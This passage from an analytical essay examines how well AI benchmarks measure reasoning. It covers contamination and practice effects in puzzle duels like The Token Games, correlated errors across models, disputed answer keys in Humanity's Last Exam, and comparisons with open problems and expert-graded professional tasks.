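|---|---|---|---|---|
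| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 66.0% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 36.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

The MuSR result is the most worrying. Olmo 3 improved by at least 20 points on stories it had not been trained on, but hardly at all on the control, a set of detective mysteries. However, its score on the mysteries was close to the 24% expected from guessing, so they may have been too hard for it to show any improvement. The duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic. On MBPP, they raised the control score by more than the benchmark score, which looks like ordinary learning.

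A second experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They added MuSR duplicates at that rate while training three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After training, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen stories than the same models trained without duplicates. Much of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

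A distortion of 10 points could reorder most of the leading models on an exam. But these results come from small models and fixed benchmarks, so it is unclear how far they apply to tournaments between frontier models. Model-written puzzles may be more exposed to contamination than expert-written ones, because a model writes from patterns it learned in training, while an expert can deliberately avoid familiar ideas. The contest setters who graded model-written programming problems found that most of the novelty came from combining known techniques. But easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so the hardest puzzles may be the least affected. Leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for duplicates.

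Henniger and Poesia publish all their duels online, which lets others check the results but also lets developers train later models on the puzzles. A future proposer could then reuse an old puzzle, and a future solver could recognise it.

### Practice on the test format

Solvers can also gain from training on the same kind of task, even if they have never seen an equivalent problem. In *PuzzleClone*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gain can be. They collected 86 puzzles from competitions, books and existing benchmarks, and rewrote each by hand as a template. A program then varied the names, numbers and conditions and calculated the new answers, producing 83,657 distinct puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, the solver has to deduce which of four foods each of three students bought. One variant of it has seven students and five foods.

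Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, was trained on most of these puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its score on the held-out puzzles rose from 14.5 to 66.0. Claude 4 Sonnet, a much more capable general model, scored 55.3 on the same test. A ranking based on these puzzles would therefore have put the small model ahead.

The model that reached 66.0 gained much less on seven other benchmarks of logic and mathematics, improving by 6.7 points on average and by 12.5 at most. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 18.4 points on these benchmarks, but that figure comes from a separate version of the model, which learned from worked solutions instead.

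Xiong and colleagues also built a second set of puzzles from the tasks in SynLogic, another collection of logic problems, and trained the same starting model on those. This shows whether practice carries over from one set of templates to another:

| Training by reinforcement learning | Original puzzles | SynLogic-based puzzles | Average of seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 9.6 | 35.9 |
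| On the original puzzles | 66.0 | 15.2 | 42.6 |
| On the SynLogic-based puzzles | 18.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 |

Practice on either set raised the score on that set by about 50 points, but on the other by only 4 to 6. Most of what the model learned was therefore specific to the templates, even though both sets contain logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. Cronbach and Meehl warned about this pattern, in which coaching raises the test score much more than the ability being tested.

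In puzzle duels, proposers can invent new types of puzzle, and practice on old types may not help much with those. But the proposers in The Token Games keep returning to remainders, text operations and hashing, so a developer could prepare a model for a large share of the puzzles by training on a few types.

Frontier models also have less to gain from practice than a weak 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues used AI agents to expand 400 families of logic puzzles into 953, then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the results. On SynLogic, the version with no previous training in reasoning rose from 8.4 to 18.7, while the version that already reasoned at length rose from 51.1 to 52.1.

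Developers are already using the exact format of The Token Games for training. Henniger and Poesia cite *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on programming puzzles written by a model. In this self-play, a model proposes puzzles and then trains on them, so it practises much the same two roles as in a duel. This overlap is hard to avoid because inexpensive tests and reinforcement learning both need answers that a program can mark. Any format that works well for ranking models is therefore likely to become a training format too.

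Self-play training in a benchmark's format doesn't necessarily distort the ratings. If it makes a model better at reasoning in general, the model deserves its higher rating. But the rating alone can't show whether the gain came from better reasoning or from familiarity with the format. If one developer uses such training and another doesn't, the tournament rankings will partly reflect that difference. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field next to each score. For a puzzle duel, the control could be problems of similar difficulty in a format that no developer is known to train on.

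### Gaps that all the models share

A tournament tests only the types of problem that its entrants write. Suppose each of 18 models has an even chance of omitting a given type. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all 18 models omit it is about 1 in 262,000. If the omissions have a common cause, such as the type's absence from the models' shared training data, the chance could be close to one in two. A tournament's coverage therefore depends on how independent its entrants are, and most of the evidence on that comes from their wrong answers.

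*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set (33% if choosing at random) and 42% of the time on the second (13% if choosing at random). More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. On the first set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, and coming from the same company with 2.2 points more.

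In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>),

where c<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models give the same answer and c<sub>exp</sub> is how often independent models with the same accuracies would. Take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions, nearly all of them questions both got right. If they in fact agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42.

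These studies probably overstate how much of the agreement comes from shared training data. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people would also agree more often than random choice predicts. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the studies will count it as a shared error. Such cases make up a growing share of a model's apparent mistakes as the model improves, which could explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy. But the agreement is sometimes so high that neither explanation seems sufficient. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

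Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a given one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

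If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both accept 3.7% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The researchers tested 15 open models from five families, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

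### Why agreement among models can't reveal a gap

Adding more models doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each model's judgment is the truth plus an error shared by all the models and an error of its own. Subtracting one model's judgment from another's removes the shared error, so no comparison among the models can detect it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that finding such an error requires an external reference point or further assumptions. Averaging doesn't remove it either. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. In the Colombian study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

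Contradictions can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent, and the test can't distinguish this from agreement on the truth.

This evidence is about the answers models give, but a tournament can also miss a skill because no model asks a question that tests it. The Token Games links the two problems by requiring proposers to supply a working answer to their own puzzles. If no model has a certain skill, proposers can't reliably write valid puzzles that require it, unless they start from a solution and build the puzzle around it. The records would show failed attempts as wrong sample solutions, but solvers would never face those puzzles. SKATE doesn't require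 a working answer from the proposer, though a model still has to think of the question.

A gap that affects every model equally doesn't change their ranking, but it makes the tournament a poor guide to their absolute ability. Duels can also correct for such a gap, because the first model to acquire the missing skill can win points by writing puzzles that require it, as long as the skill fits the format and the model identifies it as one its rivals lack.

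### When exams share the contamination

Expert-authored tests are open to the same problems. Henniger and Poesia note that GPQA is available online, and that an expert may unknowingly write a question that resembles an existing one. Spiesberger and colleagues found that even ZebraLogic's test set had leaked, with at least 49.5% of it appearing word for word in data used for the last stage of Olmo 3's training, an error that the developers have since fixed. Humanity's Last Exam had some protection when it was written, because Phan and colleagues rejected any question that the models of the day could answer, including any that those models had memorized, but this filtering doesn't protect it from what later models learn.

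If a developer trains heavily on mathematics, code and synthetic exercises, its models may score higher on both the exams and the puzzle duels without reasoning better on unfamiliar problems. This shared exposure would make the two rankings agree more closely. In the earlier worked example, two tests with unrelated specific skills correlated at 0.20 among frontier models. Adding a shared exposure effect to both scores, with half the variance of each specific skill, would raise the correlation to 0.43. Contamination can also lower the agreement, such as when some developers train on a leaked exam and others don't. The correlation alone can't show whether contamination has raised or lowered it.

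### Fresh instances and unreleased problems

Two alternatives keep some human control over the problems. One is a program that draws a new instance for each test, as in BeyondBench, the collection of 44 tasks by Srivastava and colleagues. The other is a set of human-written problems that nobody has released. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on the individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Each approach closes some routes and leaves others open:

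| Route | Puzzle duels | Generator programs | Unreleased human problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author recalls a known problem | Open | Closed for specific instances | Mostly closed, if the setters check for originality |
| Disguised equivalents | Open | Open | Narrower, if the subject is unfamiliar |
| Practice on the format | Open | Open | Open, because past problems are public |
| Gaps that all models share | Open until one model closes the gap | Closed only for the tasks that people chose | Closed, unless the setters share the gap |

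Srivastava and colleagues calculate that a new instance has less than a one in a thousand chance of matching any of a trillion training problems, assuming each task has at least 10<sup>15</sup> possible instances. For N-Queens and Boolean satisfiability, they claim only that there are more than 10<sup>12</sup> instances, a bound too low to guarantee the same protection. However, no real training set is likely to contain a trillion N-Queens puzzles.

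Different instances can be almost the same problem. The Tower of Hanoi task has 3 to 12 disks in random starting positions. With the usual three pegs, there are about 800,000 such positions, so most of the 10<sup>18</sup> instances that Srivastava and colleagues count must come from relabelling. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, nearly any worked example that teaches the general method is a duplicate of every instance. Srivastava and colleagues count such learning as legitimate, which is reasonable if the claim is that a model can solve Tower of Hanoi, but not if the claim is that it can work out how to solve an unfamiliar problem. PuzzleClone also generates fresh instances, and a small model more than quadrupled its score there with practice.

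The linguistics challenge provides better evidence about unfamiliar problems. A contestant receives a few examples from a language such as Komnzo or Yélî Dnye, works out the rules, and uses them to translate new sentences or fill gaps. Members of the olympiad's jury graded five AI systems by the standards they apply to students. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold medal cut-off of 70.0, and would have placed fourth among 255 contestants. The jury kept the problems secret until the contest, so leaks can't explain this result.

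On four-option quizzes about the languages, where guessing would score about 25%, nine models scored between 73% and 94% on background facts and between 38% and 75% on recognising words. To test whether this prior knowledge affected scores on the problems, Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background information. Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2, a change that could be due to chance. The only clear effect was on Yélî Dnye, where the average across seven models fell by 5.8 points. Even this drop may reflect a lost clue rather than lost background knowledge, because "dnye" means "language" and the name gives away that word in one of the problems.

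Developers can still train models on the format using past olympiads, just as students can practice on them. In the open part of the challenge, where teams entered small models that had to run on a single graphics processor, training on past puzzles did not improve results. This is encouraging, but the teams chose their own methods, and a large developer could train far more extensively.

The jury also found that none of the five systems identified *-a-*, a small part of the Komnzo verb that appears in sentences about the more distant past. A tournament could miss this kind of gap. The jurors also noted that the strongest models generally tended to miss broad patterns that some students found. They could see this because people had written the problems, decided which rules a full solution should contain, and read the explanations as well as the answers.

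This kind of test is hard to repeat on a large scale. The 2026 contest had five individual problems, divided into 14 tasks, which is too few to distinguish models of similar ability. The problems are no longer secret, so testing later models under the same conditions will require new problems and more of the jury's time.

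## Checks against standards outside both kinds of test

The linguistics jury could judge the models because its members knew the right answers. Comparing a tournament with Humanity's Last Exam also relies on the exam's answers being right, and experts dispute many of them.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One of its agents and several outside experts compared the official answers with published research. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that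 the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

The organisers arrived at lower figures. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, and discussed each apparent error with the question's author until everyone agreed. They removed or revised questions with similar faults, then repeated the audit on another 200. The final disagreement rate was 15.4%, though with a sample of 200 the true rate could be from about 10% to 20%.

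For biology, chemistry and health, a targeted review found disagreement on about 18% of questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the organisers and FutureHouse therefore depends on what counts as an error. Talking to a question's author can keep reviewers from rejecting a sound answer that rests on an obscure paper or laboratory experience, but it also lets the author try to persuade them. A literature search is more independent, but it can't confirm an answer that nobody has published.

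The way questions were selected probably made the problem worse. A question with a wrong answer key easily passed the organisers' difficulty filter, because a model that solved it appeared to fail. If just 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 16%. This is only an illustration, since reviewers later discarded most of the 13,000. Tournaments also favour problems that models fail, but the automatic check in The Token Games rejects wrong answers.

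*HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, sorts the original's faults into errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution. An error in the worked solution needn't affect scores if the final answer is right. Organisers can correct a wrong answer, but a question that leaves out a necessary condition may have no right answer until someone rewrites it.

### When a better test agrees less

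Wrong answer keys can change a ranking when one model shares their mistakes more often than another. Suppose 15.4% of the keys are wrong and no model ever gives the wrong answer in the key. Two models that can solve 84% and 80% of the questions would then score about 71.1% and 67.7%, in the right order. But if the weaker model shares the key's mistake on a quarter of the faulty questions, perhaps because it learned the same misconception in training, it gains 3.9 points and moves ahead.

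A good test of reasoning can therefore agree less closely with a faulty exam than a worse test does. Suppose the exam score is H = t + e, where t is reasoning ability, with a variance of 1, and e is the tendency to share the exam's mistakes, with a variance of 0.5. Test A measures only t, while test B measures both t and e. Each test also has random noise with a variance of 0.25, and t, e and the two noise terms are independent.

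| | Correlation with reasoning (t) | Correlation with the exam (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Test A = t + noise | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Test B = t + e + noise | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The test that agrees more closely with the exam is the worse one, so imperfect agreement does not by itself count against a generated test.

The makers of any new test, even a bad one, could use this defence, so it needs support in each case. For The Token Games, the evidence is mostly against it. Over the October pool, Humanity's Last Exam and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI correlate at 0.96, and the puzzles are unlikely to share the exam's mistakes about chemistry. By the earlier formula for noise, two tests could hardly correlate that strongly unless each had a reliability of at least 0.96², or 0.92. Correcting for error in both the exam and the tournament then raises their correlation from 0.69 to about 0.74 at most, so most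 of the disagreement must have some other cause. Errors in the exam's answer key could still matter among the few best models, where a couple of points decide the order.

### A refined exam in two halves

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised the exam, have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, adopted it in October 2026 in place of the original. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge:

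| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Claude Opus 5.5's overall lead comes entirely from knowledge. If a puzzle duel rated these two models equally, its result would match their ranking on reasoning but not their overall ranking.

The two halves also allow a fairly clean test of discriminant validity, because they share a format and a marking method. If a tournament measures reasoning, its rankings should agree more closely with results on the reasoning half than with results on the other half. Running the entrants of The Token Games on both halves would take little work compared with writing a new exam.

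HLE-Diamond still can't reliably rank models with similar scores. A score of 78% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each question once, and another model checks whether its answers match the key.

### Open problems

Even when an exam's answer key is perfect, somebody already knows the answers. Open problems avoid this limitation, and they can be used as tests if a computer can check or score proposed solutions. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 such problems in computing, none of which has a known best solution. One asks for a program that packs irregular blocks into the smallest possible grid. An evaluator confirms that no blocks overlap and measures how much of the grid they fill. A human expert's solution filled 87% of the grid, and GPT-5's filled 47%. Other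 problems come from researchers' unsolved questions, such as how to schedule work across cloud servers in several regions.

Mang and colleagues concluded that the models of late 2025 were far behind human experts. Their selection rule guaranteed part of this gap for the contest-style problems, since reviewers accepted a problem only if the human solution was significantly better than the best model's. The rule should distort comparisons between models less. But developers could also train on these problems using the automatic scores, as Mang and colleagues recommend, so practice on the format could affect this standard too.

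The most striking result on an open problem came from outside any benchmark. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

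Nobody had a proof of the hypothesis before this one, so an exam with an answer key could not have included the problem. A collection of open problems could have, since people can state the hypothesis in Lean and have a computer check any proof a model submits.

A single proof is of little use for ranking models. The result is partly human work, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). We also don't know how other models would have done with the same guidance and computing power.

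A model that helps with famous mathematics can also fail at simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions Alpöge's work alongside such failures, including one at counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The paper tests models on 544 easy prompts, written in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent prompts all right about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who needs every step of a job done correctly.

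### Long tasks and office work

Longer tasks come closer to the work that people want models to do. The index that Artificial Analysis published in October 2026 combines nine tests, seven of which involve practical or research tasks:

| Test | Task | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rating of 1812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work in online business software | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
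| GDP.pdf | Answering questions about long documents | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changing open-source software | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |

Six models each lead at least one of these tests, so there is no single ranking of the best models for a tournament to predict. Anyone who claims criterion validity for a reasoning benchmark has to name the work it is supposed to predict, because a puzzle duel might predict performance in research physics well but performance on office projects poorly.

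In September 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase to its index and dropped GPQA Diamond, which models had saturated. Industry experts built AA-Briefcase's projects, each of which has many linked tasks and thousands of source files. But such tests are still imitations of work. FrontierCode's standard is whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change, but automated tests and an AI judge decide this instead.

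### Executive decisions judged by people

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) used human judges throughout the main evaluation. They recruited 47 people with experience in European finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on. A task might involve a staffing decision in Germany that has to go through a works council. Each task writer wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do.

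Six models answered every task, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The experts marked each answer against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and ranked the six answers by preference. A model solved a task if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the qualities. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and the grading took more than 4,000 hours.

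Arnal and colleagues then had DeepSeek V4 Pro repeat the grading:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average quality, human graders | Average quality, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 |

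Human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 tasks, which Arnal and colleagues take as evidence that models are well below professional standard. The gap between experts and models is probably smaller than this suggests. The experts who answered these questions had also written them, along with the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten their tasks, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist. Both facts affect the comparison with people more than the ranking of the models. Even if the filter penalised other Claude models, Claude Fable 5 still came first.

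Simple programs can't mark answers like these. One standard measure, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with an expert's, scored five of the six models between 0.41 and 0.43. The experts also disagreed a good deal. Two graders' quality scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, and their checklist scores at 0.52. The order of the models was still clear, because these disagreements largely averaged out over 413 tasks.

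Arnal and colleagues conclude that no automatic method matches human evaluation. This is true of the scores, since the AI judge exaggerated the differences between the best and worst models. But it ranked all six models in the same order as the human graders did, so the case for human graders is weaker if someone only needs a ranking. The case may be stronger for models closer in ability than these six.

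### Which benchmark predicts outside results better

Henniger and Poesia compared their ratings only with other benchmarks, and Gould and colleagues did the same for SKATE. Neither comparison shows whether a model-generated benchmark predicts useful work better than an expert-written one does.

The nearest evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software projects. It correlates slightly better with the October tournament (0.72) than with Humanity's Last Exam (about 0.62). With 18 models, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5), and it would take more than a hundred models to make it significant. EuroExec provides even weaker evidence. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank in the same order on EuroExec as by total points in The Token Games, but three models would match by chance one time in six.

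A more efficient study would focus on pairs of models that the two benchmarks rank in opposite orders, because only those pairs can show which benchmark predicts better. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are one such pair. Researchers would record both benchmarks' predictions in advance, then give the two models the same new tasks at the same settings. The tasks could be open problems scored by a program and professional work judged blind by experts, and none should have been filtered using any of the competing models. If the tournament were right about 15 of 20 independent pairs, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). The researchers should also test predictions from a measure of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the tournament adds little if it doesn't predict better than that measure.

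Expert judgment would be the main expense. Each EuroExec answer took its two graders about 1.7 hours in total. At that rate, grading 20 pairs with 100 tasks per pair would take nearly 6,700 hours, whereas the whole October tournament cost $2,348. Open problems would be much cheaper to mark, but they would test only predictions about technical work.

### Problems that people could not set

Duels may have a further advantage as models overtake people. In the first version of their paper, Henniger and Poesia argue that examiners who must supply the answers can't be surprised by what a model knows. A model that had solved a problem that people had not could set it in a duel, provide its solution and win. Tartaglia did something similar in 1535, after finding a general way to solve cubic equations when no such method was publicly known. Spectators who couldn't have found his solutions could still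 check them.

Part of this advantage isn't unique to duels, because people can also set problems without knowing the answers, as in FrontierCS. Only models can contribute problems that no person would think of or could follow, but these are also the hardest to assess. A model that turns a real discovery into a puzzle earns the same point as one that hides a random secret behind a hash. Today people can tell the two apart by reading the puzzles, but only if they understand them.

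Henniger and Poesia concede that more capable models might exploit puzzles increasingly unlike the problems people create, and they present the tournament as a complement to existing benchmarks. Some of this shift may already have begun, since the two strongest proposers in October relied heavily on hashing and cryptography.

Suppose the tournament's correlation with Humanity's Last Exam fell from 0.69 to 0.30 over the next few years. The models might have progressed to kinds of reasoning that the exam doesn't cover. Skill at the puzzles might have become a speciality with no use elsewhere. Or the exam might have become too easy to separate the models, as GPQA Diamond has. Any of these would lower the correlation, so we couldn't tell which had happened from agreement with human tests.

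Results outside both kinds of test could help show whether the drift is progress or the puzzles have become irrelevant. If it is progress, models that win with unfamiliar puzzles should also find better solutions to open problems people care about than rivals that do equally well on exams. Otherwise, winning should predict little except more wins of the same kind. This check would miss an ability that didn't help with anything people want done, but few users of a ranking would need to know about such an ability.
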